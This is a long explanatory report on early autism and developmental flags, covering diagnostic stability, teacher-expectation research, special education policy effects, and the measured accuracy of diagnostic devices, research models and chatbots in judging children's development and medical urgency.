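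A 20-month-old doesn't know about a diagnostic label, so can't feel shame or relief about it. At that age, the label affects the child through the adults, by changing what services they can get, what they hope for and how they treat the child. The self-understanding that many autistic people value comes years later, and a diagnosis at six could still provide it. The case for a label at 20 months therefore depends mainly on whether it gets the child help that would otherwise come later or not at all.

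### Whether an early diagnosis lasts

An early label is harder to justify if it often stops being true. On this point, Batstra and Thoutenhoofd cite a study by Elizabeth Harstad and colleagues at Boston Children's Hospital, in which 37% of 213 toddlers no longer met the criteria for autism by ages five to seven.

There are several possible reasons, and the study can't separate them. Some of the first diagnoses may have been wrong. According to HCPLive (2023), the researchers wrote that the result may raise questions about the accuracy of those diagnoses. The children may also have outgrown the condition. Those who no longer met the criteria had better everyday skills as toddlers, and none had an intellectual disability at follow-up.

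Treatment is another possible explanation for why some children lost the diagnosis. In The Transmitter, Deborah Fein notes that 197 of the 213 children had received therapy, mostly applied behavior analysis, an intensive behavioral method, and says she might have taken the result as evidence that it works. Batstra and Thoutenhoofd object that children who had more treatment were no more likely to lose the diagnosis. Both arguments are weak. There were too few untreated children for a useful comparison, and children with the greatest difficulties tend to get the most hours of therapy, which could hide a real benefit. Harstad told HealthDay's *Almost 40% of toddlers diagnosed with autism no longer meet that diagnosis* that therapy may work better for some children than for others, but that the team was "not able to show that".

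The families were also mostly white and affluent, in a region with plenty of services. Fein regards 37% as an upper limit, since most earlier studies found that 10% to 20% of children lose the diagnosis. The researchers warn that children who lose it may still have some difficulties, and those in the study were still only five to seven.

*Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2024), a review for the UK's screening committee, covers five studies of whether children found through screening kept their autism diagnosis. Between 72% and 100% of such children did, usually over about two years. The top of that range is misleading. Of the two studies that reported 100%, one seems to have had only about nine such children, judging by its margin of error. In the other, clinicians could postpone the diagnosis when they were unsure, and 71% of the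 postponed cases turned out not to be autism. The 72% comes from the only study in which the second assessors didn't know the first result, so it couldn't influence them. That study was also small, and the true figure could be anywhere from 53% to 86%.

Longer studies are no more consistent. *Longitudinal Predictors of Adaptive Functioning in Emerging Adults* cites earlier results from the same project, in which 48% to 78% of people diagnosed in childhood or adolescence still met the criteria as young adults. In Boston, 61% of the girls lost the diagnosis, compared with 32% of the boys. However, in *Girls With Social and/or Attention Deficit Re-Examined in Young Adulthood*, 88% of 42 women diagnosed as girls still had the diagnosis. These women may have had more obvious autism as girls.

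Some of this variation depends on the child's abilities. *Short-term and Long-term Stability of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2)* describes a study that followed 155 people, all referred for possible autism, from age 2 to 25. About 18% gained or lost the diagnosis, including 29% of those with a verbal IQ above 70 and 9% of those below 70. Early diagnoses are thus less stable in more able children, who are probably the ones more likely to be diagnosed if screening widens or if parents with no particular worry consult a chatbot.

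## Whether expectations make a flag come true

Suppose the parent of the 20-month-old with a handful of words reads a chatbot's reply and concludes that the child can't say more. The parent stops waiting for her to ask for the cup and hands it over. She gets less practice talking, and six months later she is further behind than she would have been. The flag now looks right, partly because it changed how the parent treated her. Another parent might respond to the same reply by reading to the child every evening, and the child might catch up, which would make the flag look wrong.

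The sociologist Robert Merton named the first pattern a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. *Idea Technology and Ideology* (Schwartz, 2021) quotes his definition, in which a false belief leads to behavior that "makes the originally false conception come true". For a developmental flag to come true this way, an adult has to believe it and act differently because of it, and the child has to change as a result. Nearly all the evidence on these steps concerns teachers and schoolchildren, not parents and toddlers.

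Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, gives two other reasons an expectation can appear to come true. A teacher who expects a boy to struggle with reading may have judged him well. Or the teacher may show what Jussim calls bias, marking the boy's work more harshly than identical work from another child, which changes his grade but not his reading. Bias could easily affect developmental flags, because most screening questionnaires rely on a parent's account. A parent who has read that their child may be autistic will probably notice every time the child fails to look up, and may answer the next M-CHAT accordingly. A second positive result would then be weak confirmation of the first.

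### Whether teachers believe a label and act on it

Kashikar, Lüke and Grosche (2025) ran an experiment with 413 German teachers, reported in *Effects of Diagnostic Labels for Students With Learning Problems*. All the teachers read the same short description of L., an invented ten-year-old who had struggled with reading, writing and arithmetic since first grade. Some also read that L. had a "learning disability", others that L. had "special learning needs", and the rest saw no label. German schools officially replaced the first term with the second, but many teachers still use the old one.

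Without a label, 74% of teachers thought that L. had one of these conditions. Among teachers who saw and remembered a label, the share was 89% for "special learning needs" and 93% for "learning disability". So the labels made the diagnosis more believable, although L.'s problems were severe enough that most teachers believed it without one.

The labels did not make L. seem less competent or less warm, and they did not lower teachers' predictions for the next class test. But teachers who remembered the words "learning disability" expected L. to leave school with a lower qualification and thought a university degree less likely. Of these teachers, 49% recommended a special school, compared with 27% of those who saw no label.

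A third of the teachers who saw a label did not remember it, and Kashikar and colleagues analyzed them separately. Separating them weakens the randomization, because teachers who remember a label may differ from those who forget it. A fairer comparison, using the published counts, includes all the teachers who saw either label. Of these, 39% recommended a special school, still well above 27%. The effect on this recommendation seems real, but smaller than the main comparison suggests.

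A teacher who expected less of L. after reading the older term, "learning disability", may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from new information rather than acted on prejudice. Weak cognitive abilities are part of the German criteria for a learning disability but not of those for special learning needs.

The experiment measured only what teachers said they would do, so its evidence on the second step is weaker. The labels did not affect the difficulty of the multiplication problems teachers chose for L. Teachers who remembered "special learning needs" were more willing to adapt their lessons to improve L.'s performance than those who remembered "learning disability", though neither group differed clearly from teachers who saw no label. But the choice of school is itself a serious action. In some German states a teacher's school recommendation is binding, so a label could change a child's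 education even if daily teaching stayed the same.

Low expectations don't always lead to less effort. Special education teachers expected a lower qualification for L. than general teachers did, with or without a label, yet they intended to do more to improve L.'s performance. Jussim reports that in studies of real classrooms, teachers tend to be warmer toward students they expect to do well and to demand more of them. Those students get more chances to master difficult material and may become more motivated. A label is most likely to hold a child back if it leads a teacher to be less warm, demand less and give the child fewer of those chances.

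### From a teacher's expectation to a child's scores

In *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported the best-known attempt to test whether teachers' expectations affect their pupils. They gave an ordinary intelligence test to the pupils of an elementary school where most of the children were poor. They chose a fifth of the pupils at random and told the teachers that the test had identified these children as about to make rapid progress. Eight months later, these children had gained nearly 4 IQ points more than their classmates. The difference was largest in the first and second grades.

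Critics soon attacked the result. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) recounts the objections of psychologist Robert Thorndike, who pointed out that young children's scores on a written test depend heavily on whether they try. The teachers also gave the final test themselves, so they may have coached the children they expected to do well. Jussim adds that some scores are hard to believe. One child's IQ supposedly rose from 17 to 110 and another's from 113 to 211. Without five such children, the difference between the groups disappears.

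*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) reports that Rosenthal soon repeated the experiment at another school and found no effect. Only about a third of all replications succeeded, though Rosenthal's defenders pointed out that chance alone would produce a success in about one in twenty.

Raudenbush found a likely explanation for the mixed results. He combined 18 experiments on IQ and sorted them by how long the teachers had known their pupils before receiving the false information. The last column is based on a standard deviation of 15 points.

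| Weeks teachers had known the pupils | Experiments | Average advantage (standard deviations) | IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 1 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 | −1 |

Teachers who know a child seem to trust their own judgment more than a researcher's list. In one experiment that began after about 19 weeks of teaching, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that they had not expected the children on the list to improve. Rosenthal's failed replication is consistent with this, since those teachers had known their pupils for about three weeks.

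Coaching probably can't explain the whole effect. In the experiments where teachers had known the children for two weeks or less, the named children still gained more when the testers didn't know who was on the list. The role of timing is less certain, because Raudenbush compared different experiments, and researchers who approached teachers early also tended to make the false information more convincing.

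The effect was clear in the first, second and seventh grades and almost absent in between. Seventh grade was often the first year at a new school, which suggests that the child's age matters less than whether the teachers have already formed an opinion. A developmental flag is therefore most likely to influence a teacher who reads it before meeting the child, for instance on an enrollment form. If the label stays in the child's file, it can influence a new teacher every fall. Parents have known their child from birth and should be harder to persuade, but those who ask a chatbot may do so because they don't trust their own judgment.

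### How large the effect is in ordinary classrooms

Teachers usually base their expectations on a child's actual work, not on information a researcher made up. In the studies Jussim reviewed, these expectations, measured early in the school year, predicted achievement at the end of the year, after controlling for earlier achievement and family background. The typical effect was 0.1 to 0.2, so if a teacher's expectation of a child was a full standard deviation too low, the child would end the year 1.5 to 3 points lower on a test with a standard deviation of 15.

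Jussim attributes two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between expectations and later achievement to accurate judgment, and the rest to self-fulfilling prophecies. In *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) conclude that accuracy may explain more of the link than self-fulfilling prophecies, and leave open whether the prophecies do more harm than good. In *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, Jussim makes the case more forcefully and criticizes researchers for picking out studies that make expectations look powerful.

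Jussim has argued this side of the debate for decades, but Raudenbush's figures are no more dramatic. The average effect on IQ across all 18 experiments was 0.11 standard deviations. An earlier review that Raudenbush cites found 0.16 for IQ and 0.38 for school achievement. The larger effect on achievement makes sense if teachers mainly influence how much material a child gets to learn.

The smaller classroom figures may understate the effect of a wrong flag. They are small partly because teachers' own expectations are usually about right, so there are few false expectations that could come true. A wrong flag introduces an error from outside, much as the researchers did in the experiments. But the researchers gave teachers good news, and Jussim interprets the evidence as showing that high expectations raise achievement more than low ones reduce it. A discouraging flag might therefore have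 less effect than a list of promising children.

Researchers have found some of the largest effects of expectations among Black students, students from poorer families and students who had done badly before. In Philadelphia, Guthrie and colleagues found that autism screening was wrong more often for children of color and children from lower-income households. The children most likely to get a false alarm may therefore be the ones whom low expectations hurt most, although the two findings come from children of very different ages.

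Jussim also thinks diagnostic labels are a particularly powerful source of expectations because they seem scientific, and notes that large minorities of students have the wrong label. A percentage from an AI tool might seem similarly authoritative, but none of these studies tested one.

Cadman and colleagues' Ontario trial tested something closer to a real developmental flag, because in its follow-up program a nurse talked to teachers about the children who had failed the screen. These children later did as well at school as children who had failed the screen but received no follow-up. If the program lowered teachers' expectations, either the harm was too small to detect or the extra help made up for it.

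### Labels that come with help

In 2005, Texas told school districts to limit special education to 8.5% of their students. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from about 13% to that level. The federal government ruled in 2018 that the cap was illegal. The cap gave researchers a rare chance to see what happens when children lose special education for reasons unrelated to their needs.

In *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education*, Ballis and Heath (2021) compared districts that had to make large cuts with districts that were already near the cap. They followed students who had been in special education in fifth grade. In the average district, the policy made these students 3.7 percentage points more likely to lose their place in special education, 2.0 points less likely to finish high school, and 1.2 points less likely to enroll in college.

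These averages include the many students who stayed in special education. For those who lost their place because of the cap, Ballis and Heath estimate that the chance of finishing high school fell by 52 percentage points. Most of the decline came from students with fairly mild disabilities who already spent most of the day in ordinary classrooms. Critics of labeling would expect these students to gain the most from leaving special education. If their teachers did start to expect more of them, the benefit was much smaller than the harm from losing support.

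Part of the decline may come from graduation rules, because students in special education can sometimes graduate without passing the state's exit exam. Ballis and Heath doubt that this explains all of it, since the largest declines were among students who would probably have taken the exam anyway. Chalkbeat's *Hit hardest by Texas’ illegal special education cap* (2019) is more cautious about what the results show about the services themselves, citing studies that linked special education to higher test scores but also one that found little evidence of benefits for graduation or adult income.

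The Texas students had also been labeled for some time before they lost the services. Ballis and Heath point out that a child who never enters special education avoids any stigma and never comes to rely on the support. Never labeling a child could therefore have different results from withdrawing help later.

Texas also limited the overrepresentation of Black students in special education, and this seems to have had the opposite effect. In *Direct and Spillover Effects of Limiting Minority Student Access to Special Education*, Ballis and Heath report small gains for Black students. Their Brookings summary, *Special education*, reports that in districts under pressure from this limit, Black students who were in special education before the policy began became 2% more likely to finish high school and 4.6% more likely to enroll in college.

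Ballis and Heath suspect that schools in these districts had put more Black students in special education by mistake. On this reading, special education helps children who need it and harms those who don't, perhaps because it places them in separate classes or leads teachers to expect less. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers could not see which students were misclassified or what their teachers expected. Black students in general education also did slightly better. Some of them may have avoided a wrong label later, but something else in these districts may also have changed.

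Parents also seem to adjust their behavior. Ballis, Dieckmann and Rosa (2025), in *Sibling Spillovers and Special Education Access*, found that when a Texas child became more likely to lose special education, a sibling in general education did better in the long run. They think this was mainly because parents divided their resources differently between their children. This is some evidence that a child's official status changes what parents do at home, but not that it changes what they expect.

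Special education can bring a classroom aide, therapy or small-group teaching, but a chatbot's flag brings none of these by itself. A flag seems most likely to become self-fulfilling when the family is stuck on a waiting list, because adults may expect less of the child without giving her any more help.

### How a harmful flag can look accurate

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a tool can harm the people it flags and still predict well after release. A developer who checks only how well the tool predicts could therefore miss this kind of harm.

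They measure accuracy with the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which describes how well a tool ranks people by risk. It is the probability that the tool gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen child who turns out to have the problem than to a randomly chosen child who doesn't, with a tie counting as half. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1.

A hypothetical tool flags 100 of 200 preschoolers as likely to read late. If nobody sees the flags, 50 of the flagged children and 80 of the unflagged children learn to read on time. That makes 70 late readers, 50 of them flagged, and 130 on-time readers, 80 of them unflagged. In a random pair of one late reader and one on-time reader, the probability that the tool flagged only the late reader is 50/70 × 80/130, or 0.44. The probability of a tie, where it flagged both or neither, is 0.45. Adding half of the tie probability to 0.44 gives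 an AUC of 0.66.

Now the teachers see the flags. They give the flagged children easier books and call on them less often, and only 40 of these children learn to read on time. Nothing changes for the others. The table's second-to-last column shows this result, and the last column shows what would happen if the teachers instead gave the flagged children effective extra help.

| | Nobody sees the flags | Teachers ask less | Extra help works |
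|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged children who read on time | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Unflagged children who read on time | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Flags that turn out right (PPV) | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The tool looks better on both measures when teachers ask less of flagged children and ten more read late, but it looks worse when the help works and twenty more read on time. If the help worked so well that 80 of the flagged children read on time, the AUC would fall to 0.5, which is no better than chance. A company that relied only on these measures would therefore keep a harmful tool and withdraw a helpful one.

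Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a cancer clinic that uses a model to predict survival and reserves radiotherapy for the patients expected to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumors, but radiation works better on fast-growing ones. The patients denied radiotherapy die sooner than they would have with it, and the model's predictions still look as accurate as before.

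Their proof covers a simple situation. Before release, everyone gets the same treatment. Afterwards, the tool divides people into two groups, and only one of them keeps the treatment. If the treatment helps both groups and the one with the worse outlook loses it, the AUC cannot fall, however accurate the tool was at first. In the reading example, the treatment is ordinary, demanding teaching. In real classrooms, teachers already treated children differently before any tool arrived, so a rising AUC doesn't prove harm, but it isn't evidence of safety either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the FDA's guiding principles for AI devices seem to focus on predictive performance when they discuss monitoring after release.

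Calibration, by contrast, can worsen whether the response to a flag harms or helps children. Suppose the reading tool gives each flagged child a 50% risk of reading late and each unflagged child a 20% risk, and both figures are right as long as nobody sees them. The stated 50% would become too low if teachers asked less of the flagged children and 60% of them read late, and too high if extra help worked and only 30% did.

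Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a tool is well calibrated both before and after release, it hasn't changed the average outcome for any group it distinguishes by risk. Either adults treated the children as they had before, or the new treatment made no difference on average, though some children within a group could have gained while others lost. So when a maker reports that a tool's probabilities stayed perfectly accurate in everyday use, the tool may not have helped anyone.

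Developers often update a poorly calibrated model with new data. In the harmful case, the updated tool would give flagged children a 60% risk and be well calibrated again. The ten extra late readers would then be included in the expected rate.

These effects apply most directly to predictions about a child's future. Expectations have less opportunity to affect the result when a device such as Canvas Dx estimates whether a child is autistic now and a clinician assesses the child soon afterwards. But a flag can still contribute to its own confirmation, as may have happened in Philadelphia, where a positive screen could prompt the assessment that led to a diagnosis.

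### Wisconsin's dropout scores

To find out whether a flag changed anything, researchers must compare flagged children with similar children whose teachers saw no flag. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System came close to providing this comparison. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department used it to calculate how likely each public middle school student was to graduate from high school on time. The calculation used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, race and family income, and schools could look up the results online.

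Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that the system sorted students well. About 97% of those it rated low risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high risk. But a teacher who took "high risk" to mean that a student would not graduate on time would usually have been wrong.

The state used cutoffs to turn the scores into risk categories. Two students just on either side of a cutoff were almost identical, but schools saw one of them in a higher category. Perdomo and colleagues estimate that the higher category raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. This makes a large self-fulfilling harm unlikely for students near a cutoff, but a small harm or no effect is still possible.

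School counselors mainly used the scores to decide which new ninth graders needed attention first. Staff didn't know these students yet, and Raudenbush's results suggest that outside information has the most influence at that point. This makes the lack of visible harm more reassuring, although the scores may have had less influence on classroom teachers than on counselors.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state neither told schools how to respond to the scores nor systematically collected data on how they responded, so it is unknown what schools did with the ratings. Some students may have received useful help while others met lower expectations, and the two effects could have partly canceled out. Alternatively, most schools may have looked at the ratings without changing what they did.

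Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed a score for each student. In Wisconsin, information about a student's school and district was about as useful as individual scores for identifying students who needed help. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Extra support for whole schools would reach many of the same students without giving teachers a reason to expect less of any one of them. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the finding may not hold in places with a very different population and geography, such as New York City. Information about a group also can't replace an individual judgment about whether a particular 20-month-old needs a hearing test.

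## How AI tools and chatbots judge developmental concerns

The AI tools with the best evidence are the ones the fewest parents use. Trials have compared two authorized diagnostic aids, Canvas Dx and EarliPoint, with specialists' assessments of the same children. Research models have been tested mainly on recordings their developers collected. General chatbots reach far more families, but the most direct comparison between a chatbot and pediatricians dates from 2024.

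### Canvas Dx and the children it doesn't answer for

Canvas Dx combines observations from three people. A parent answers a questionnaire in a phone app and uploads videos of the child, a trained analyst watches the videos and answers questions about the child's behavior, and a clinician fills in a separate questionnaire. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, an algorithm turns the answers into a number between 1 and 6. The output is "Positive for ASD" above an upper threshold, "Negative for ASD" below a lower one, and "No Result" if the algorithm can't reach a reliable answer.

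Cognoa tested the device at 14 US sites on children aged 18 months to 5 years whose parent or clinician was already concerned about their development. One specialist diagnosed each child in person, and another reviewed a video of the assessment. If the two disagreed, a third decided. In all, 425 children completed both the device's assessment and the specialists'.

| Canvas Dx output | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
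|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

Among the 135 children who got a result, the positive predictive value was 81% (63 of 78) and the negative predictive value was 98% (56 of 57). The other 68% of children got no result.

Returning "No Result" for some children keeps Canvas Dx's other answers reliable. If a clinic treated every "No Result" as a positive, it would flag 368 of the 425 children, and only 33% of those flags would be correct. If it treated them all as negatives, the negative predictive value would fall from 98% to 83%. A single cutoff between these extremes would probably do better than the worse of the two, but it would still give many families a wrong answer where Canvas Dx gives no answer.

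Canvas Dx doesn't give every child a result, so it finds far fewer autistic children than its published sensitivity of 98% suggests. That figure is based only on the 64 autistic children who got a result, 63 of whom were flagged. The device flagged only 52% of all 122 autistic children in the trial. Of the 303 children who weren't autistic, only 56 (18%) got a negative result.

Children who received "No Result" in the trial were slightly less likely to be autistic than the children overall (20% versus 29%), though parents may take it as a hint that something is wrong. These families still need the assessment they would have needed without Canvas Dx. But a clinic with a long waiting list could gain a lot if the device settled a third of its cases early.

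The trial enrolled 711 children, but its results omit 126 who never completed the device's inputs and another 160 who never completed the specialist assessment. Cognoa also excluded children with known deafness, epilepsy, certain genetic conditions or a history of neglect, and the FDA warns that the device may be unreliable for them. The 20-month-old with a handful of words should therefore have a hearing test before anyone relies on Canvas Dx.

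In April 2025 the FDA cleared a plan that lets Cognoa retrain the algorithm, change its thresholds and add features without applying for a new clearance, as long as the changes stay within the plan. Innolitics' *Canvas Dx* shows that the company ran no new clinical study for this clearance. Cognoa also renamed "No Result" to "Indeterminate". Updated versions might give results for more children, and the trial's accuracy figures might no longer apply to those versions.

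The updates will use data from everyday practice. If clinicians' diagnoses there partly depend on the device, a retrained algorithm would learn in part from its own earlier outputs, and its mistakes could look like correct diagnoses. Cognoa could avoid this by checking new versions against diagnoses by specialists who haven't seen the device's output, as it did in the original trial.

### EarliPoint's borderline range

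EarliPoint's score usually falls between −30 and +30, and a lower score points toward autism. The new borderline range covers scores from just above 0 to 3, all of which used to count as negative.

Innolitics gives results for 812 children aged 16 to 95 months from two trials. Of these, 136 had borderline scores.

| | Borderline counted as negative | Borderline left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 69% | 80% |
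| Specificity | 85% | 81% |
| PPV | 81% | 81% |
| NPV | 74% | 80% |

The new range makes a negative result somewhat safer to rely on but doesn't change how reliable a positive one is, because no positive score became borderline. The gain in sensitivity comes from leaving 55 autistic children out of the calculation, since the device still flags the same 272.

A borderline result gives a clinician little information. Of the 136 children with such scores, 40% were autistic, not far below the 49% in the whole group. The clearance documents argue that these children have a distinct profile and aren't a mixture of autistic and non-autistic children, because a borderline score changes the odds of autism by a different amount than a positive or negative score does. But a mixture of children near the cutoff would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the profile is distinct. The advice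 to assess these children further is sensible either way.

The trials also left out 252 of the original 1,064 children because the expert clinicians weren't certain of their diagnoses. An uncertain diagnosis is a poor standard for judging a device, but these children are probably the hardest to diagnose, and a doctor would most want help with them. With the borderline cases also excluded, the accuracy figures cover 64% of the children.

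Extending the age limit also made negative results less reliable. Experts diagnosed autism in 13% of the children aged 16 to 30 months who had a negative EarliPoint result, and in 26% of the older children who had one.

### Why the same PPV means different things

Canvas Dx and EarliPoint both had a positive predictive value of 81%, but a much smaller share of the children tested with Canvas Dx were autistic. Canvas Dx therefore has a higher positive likelihood ratio, meaning that a positive result from it is stronger evidence of autism.

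| | Canvas Dx | EarliPoint |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the analysis | 425 | 812 |
| Share who were autistic | 29% | 49% |
| No clear result | 68% | 17% |
| PPV in the trials | 81% | 81% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 10.4 | 4.6 |
| PPV at a base rate of 3.2% | 26% | 13% |

The last row assumes that 1 in 31 children is autistic, the US rate cited in *ASD-FEAT* (Liaqat, Helvaci and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a clinic ran Canvas Dx on 1,000 toddlers, whether or not anyone was worried about them, and 32 were autistic. If Canvas Dx abstained as it did in the trial, it would flag about 17 autistic toddlers and 48 others, which gives the PPV of 26% in the table. The published sensitivity and specificity, which exclude children without a result, would instead give about 31 correct flags and 205 wrong ones, a PPV of 13%.

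These estimates for ordinary toddlers are unreliable. Most children in an unselected group are developing typically, and it may be easier to rule out autism in them than in the children in the trials. Autistic children in such a group may have milder signs and be easier to miss. Neither device is meant for children about whom nobody has a concern. The calculation mainly shows why a preschool that read "81%" in a brochure shouldn't expect four out of five flags to be right.

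### Models that read video

Liaqat and colleagues did this base-rate calculation for their own model, which researchers still rarely do. Their dataset covers 318 children, 54 of them autistic, in 1,886 short play sessions between the ages of 6 and 36 months. Software detects when a child looks at a face or an object, smiles, or makes a sound. A second model then estimates the likelihood of autism from how often and how long the child does these things.

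| Source of the behavior data | AUC | PPV in the study group | PPV at 3.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 0.88 | 26% | 13% |
| Software | 0.82 | 20% | 9% |

At a realistic base rate, about ten of every eleven flags from the fully automated model would be wrong, despite its AUC of 0.82. Even with human coders, seven of every eight would be wrong. Liaqat and colleagues conclude that the model isn't ready to use as a screener, though it might become part of a multi-stage screening process.

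The software's errors also compound. Replacing the human coding of any single behavior with the software's made almost no difference, but replacing the coding of all the behaviors did make a difference. A smile counts as social only if the child is looking at someone's face, so a mistake about where the child is looking also makes the count of social smiles wrong.

They also found that at 24 months, non-autistic toddlers made about nine sounds a minute with a parent and five with an unfamiliar examiner, while autistic toddlers made three to four with either. A parent's description can't easily capture this difference, because the parent mostly sees the child at home. But at 18 months the difference was too weak to be useful, and there were only nine visits by autistic children, so it is unclear whether it would help with a 20-month-old.

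The practice of adjusting PPV to a realistic base rate came partly from a 2023 study of SenseToKnow by Perochon and colleagues. SenseToKnow is an app that records a toddler's behavior while short films play on a tablet. Liaqat and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 87.8% from that study. A tool with this sensitivity, used where 3.2% of children are autistic, could wrongly flag no more than about 3% of non-autistic children for half its flags to be correct. Liaqat and colleagues' automated model wrongly flagged 23% of them.

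*A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ASDchat, a model that analyzes a 5-to-10-minute video of a child with an adult. It gives a probability of autism and lists the behaviors behind that estimate, with the time of each behavior and whether it counts for or against autism. For example, the list might include the child not responding to a greeting at 120 seconds but holding the examiner's gaze at 300. Because the behaviors are timed, a clinician can replay those moments and disagree with the model's assessment.

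A list of evidence is a much better basis for a second opinion than a bare score, although the list isn't always right. In a test on 100 recordings, the model invented 11% of the evidence it listed, compared with 66% for a version not trained on such evidence. The model scored only 53% on placing behaviors at the right time.

ASDchat's headline AUC of 0.95 comes from comparing autistic children with typically developing children. The AUC fell to 0.86 when the comparison group also included children with other disorders, and to 0.72 when it included only children with other disorders. The last figure matters most to a clinic, because many children who arrive with a concern do have a problem, and the clinic has to identify which one. The children were at least three years old, so the results don't show how well ASDchat works for toddlers.

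Chen and colleagues' main results don't include a positive predictive value (PPV) at a realistic base rate. In their tests, the model flagged roughly the same share of children as were autistic in its training data, which was about half in the comparison with typical children. Flagging half of children in the general population would give a PPV below 7%, even if the model caught every autistic child. A screening program would need a much stricter cutoff, which would also miss more autistic children.

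### Language models scoring an assessment

A language model given a description of a child may not draw the line between typical and worrying behavior where clinicians do. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?*, using transcripts from the ADOS-2, a standard autism observation. A model scored eight aspects of each child's speech and social behavior, such as conversation and rapport, from 0 to 2.

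On the 40 children in the main test, agreement with the clinicians was between 0.22 and 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Showing the model examples that clinicians had scored didn't fix this. When the researchers deliberately gave the examples wrong scores, about a third of the model's answers changed, but its agreement with clinicians only fell from 0.25 to 0.23. A larger model behaved the same way.

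The model seems to have had trouble mainly with the scoring scale. Its graded judgments ranked the children better than its final scores did, and a statistical correction raised agreement to 0.46. Lin and colleagues found this in an unplanned follow-up analysis of a small group of children, so it needs repeating. If it holds for chatbots, a chatbot could correctly rank one toddler's description as more worrying than another's and still be wrong about whether either child needs an assessment. Adding a few expert examples to the chatbot's instructions might change its answers without making them more accurate.

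Transcripts also leave out eye contact, gestures and facial expressions. A parent who types three sentences about a child leaves out much more.

### ChatGPT was less worried than pediatricians

Researchers at Cohen Children's Medical Center compared whether ChatGPT and pediatricians considered each of 108 concerns about children up to five years old normal or abnormal. ChatGPT was less concerned than the pediatricians in 36% of cases and more concerned in 5%, according to Medical Xpress' *ChatGPT found to display lower concern for child development 'warning signs'* (2024).

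The gap was widest for social, emotional and behavioral concerns and for children over one. Most questions a parent might ask about autism fall into these groups. Pediatricians who rely on judgment already miss many children with delays, so a chatbot with an even higher threshold for concern could miss more of them.

But the comparison used the pediatricians' opinions as its standard and didn't follow the children to see who had a lasting problem, so some concerns the doctors called abnormal might have resolved without help. The results also come from a conference abstract, and the ChatGPT of early 2024 was far less capable than today's models.

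There seems to be no comparable published test of the chatbots parents were using in late 2026, although a small study or conference abstract would be easy to miss. So nobody can say with much confidence whether current chatbots flag too many children or too few, but the 2024 result is a good reason not to assume they flag too many.

### ChatGPT Health and how soon to see a doctor

A larger test from 2026 concerned medical urgency instead of development. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January as a consumer service that includes advice on how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 variations, for a total of 960 responses. Half the cases had a single correct answer:

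| Correct advice | Right | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35% | See a doctor |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93% | – |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 77% | – |
| Go to the emergency department | 48% | See a doctor within 24–48 hours |

ChatGPT Health thus tended to recommend a middle level of urgency. That is usually right for a child with a possible delay, because an appointment in the next few weeks is soon enough. For a typically developing child, the right advice is often to keep watching at home, and when staying home was the right advice, ChatGPT Health sent 65% of people to a doctor unnecessarily.

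This may be consistent with the 2024 comparison, because a chatbot can call a child's behavior normal and still suggest seeing a doctor to be safe. Researchers would see too little concern if they asked only whether the child is normal, but might see too much if they asked what the parent should do.

For people who could stay at home, ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 95% of responses when it had only their symptoms and history, and in 34% when it also had findings such as test results. For example, it told a young man with a mild sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses based on symptoms and history alone, but in none of the 16 responses when the case also included a negative strep test and a normal blood count.

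A parent asking about a late talker nearly always lacks test results, and may have no hearing test or completed questionnaire to mention. If chatbots treat developmental questions as they treated the man without test results, they will often recommend an appointment simply because they can't rule a problem out. The evidence for this is limited, because the test wasn't about child development and only eight of its cases belonged in the stay-at-home group. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) lists pediatric care among the subjects the researchers hope to study next.

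The finding about emergencies is narrow because the four emergency cases covered only two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 responses that weren't urgent enough. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 further responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer also objected that the variations mostly left the advice unchanged, so the 960 responses were a much weaker stress test than readers might assume from the total.

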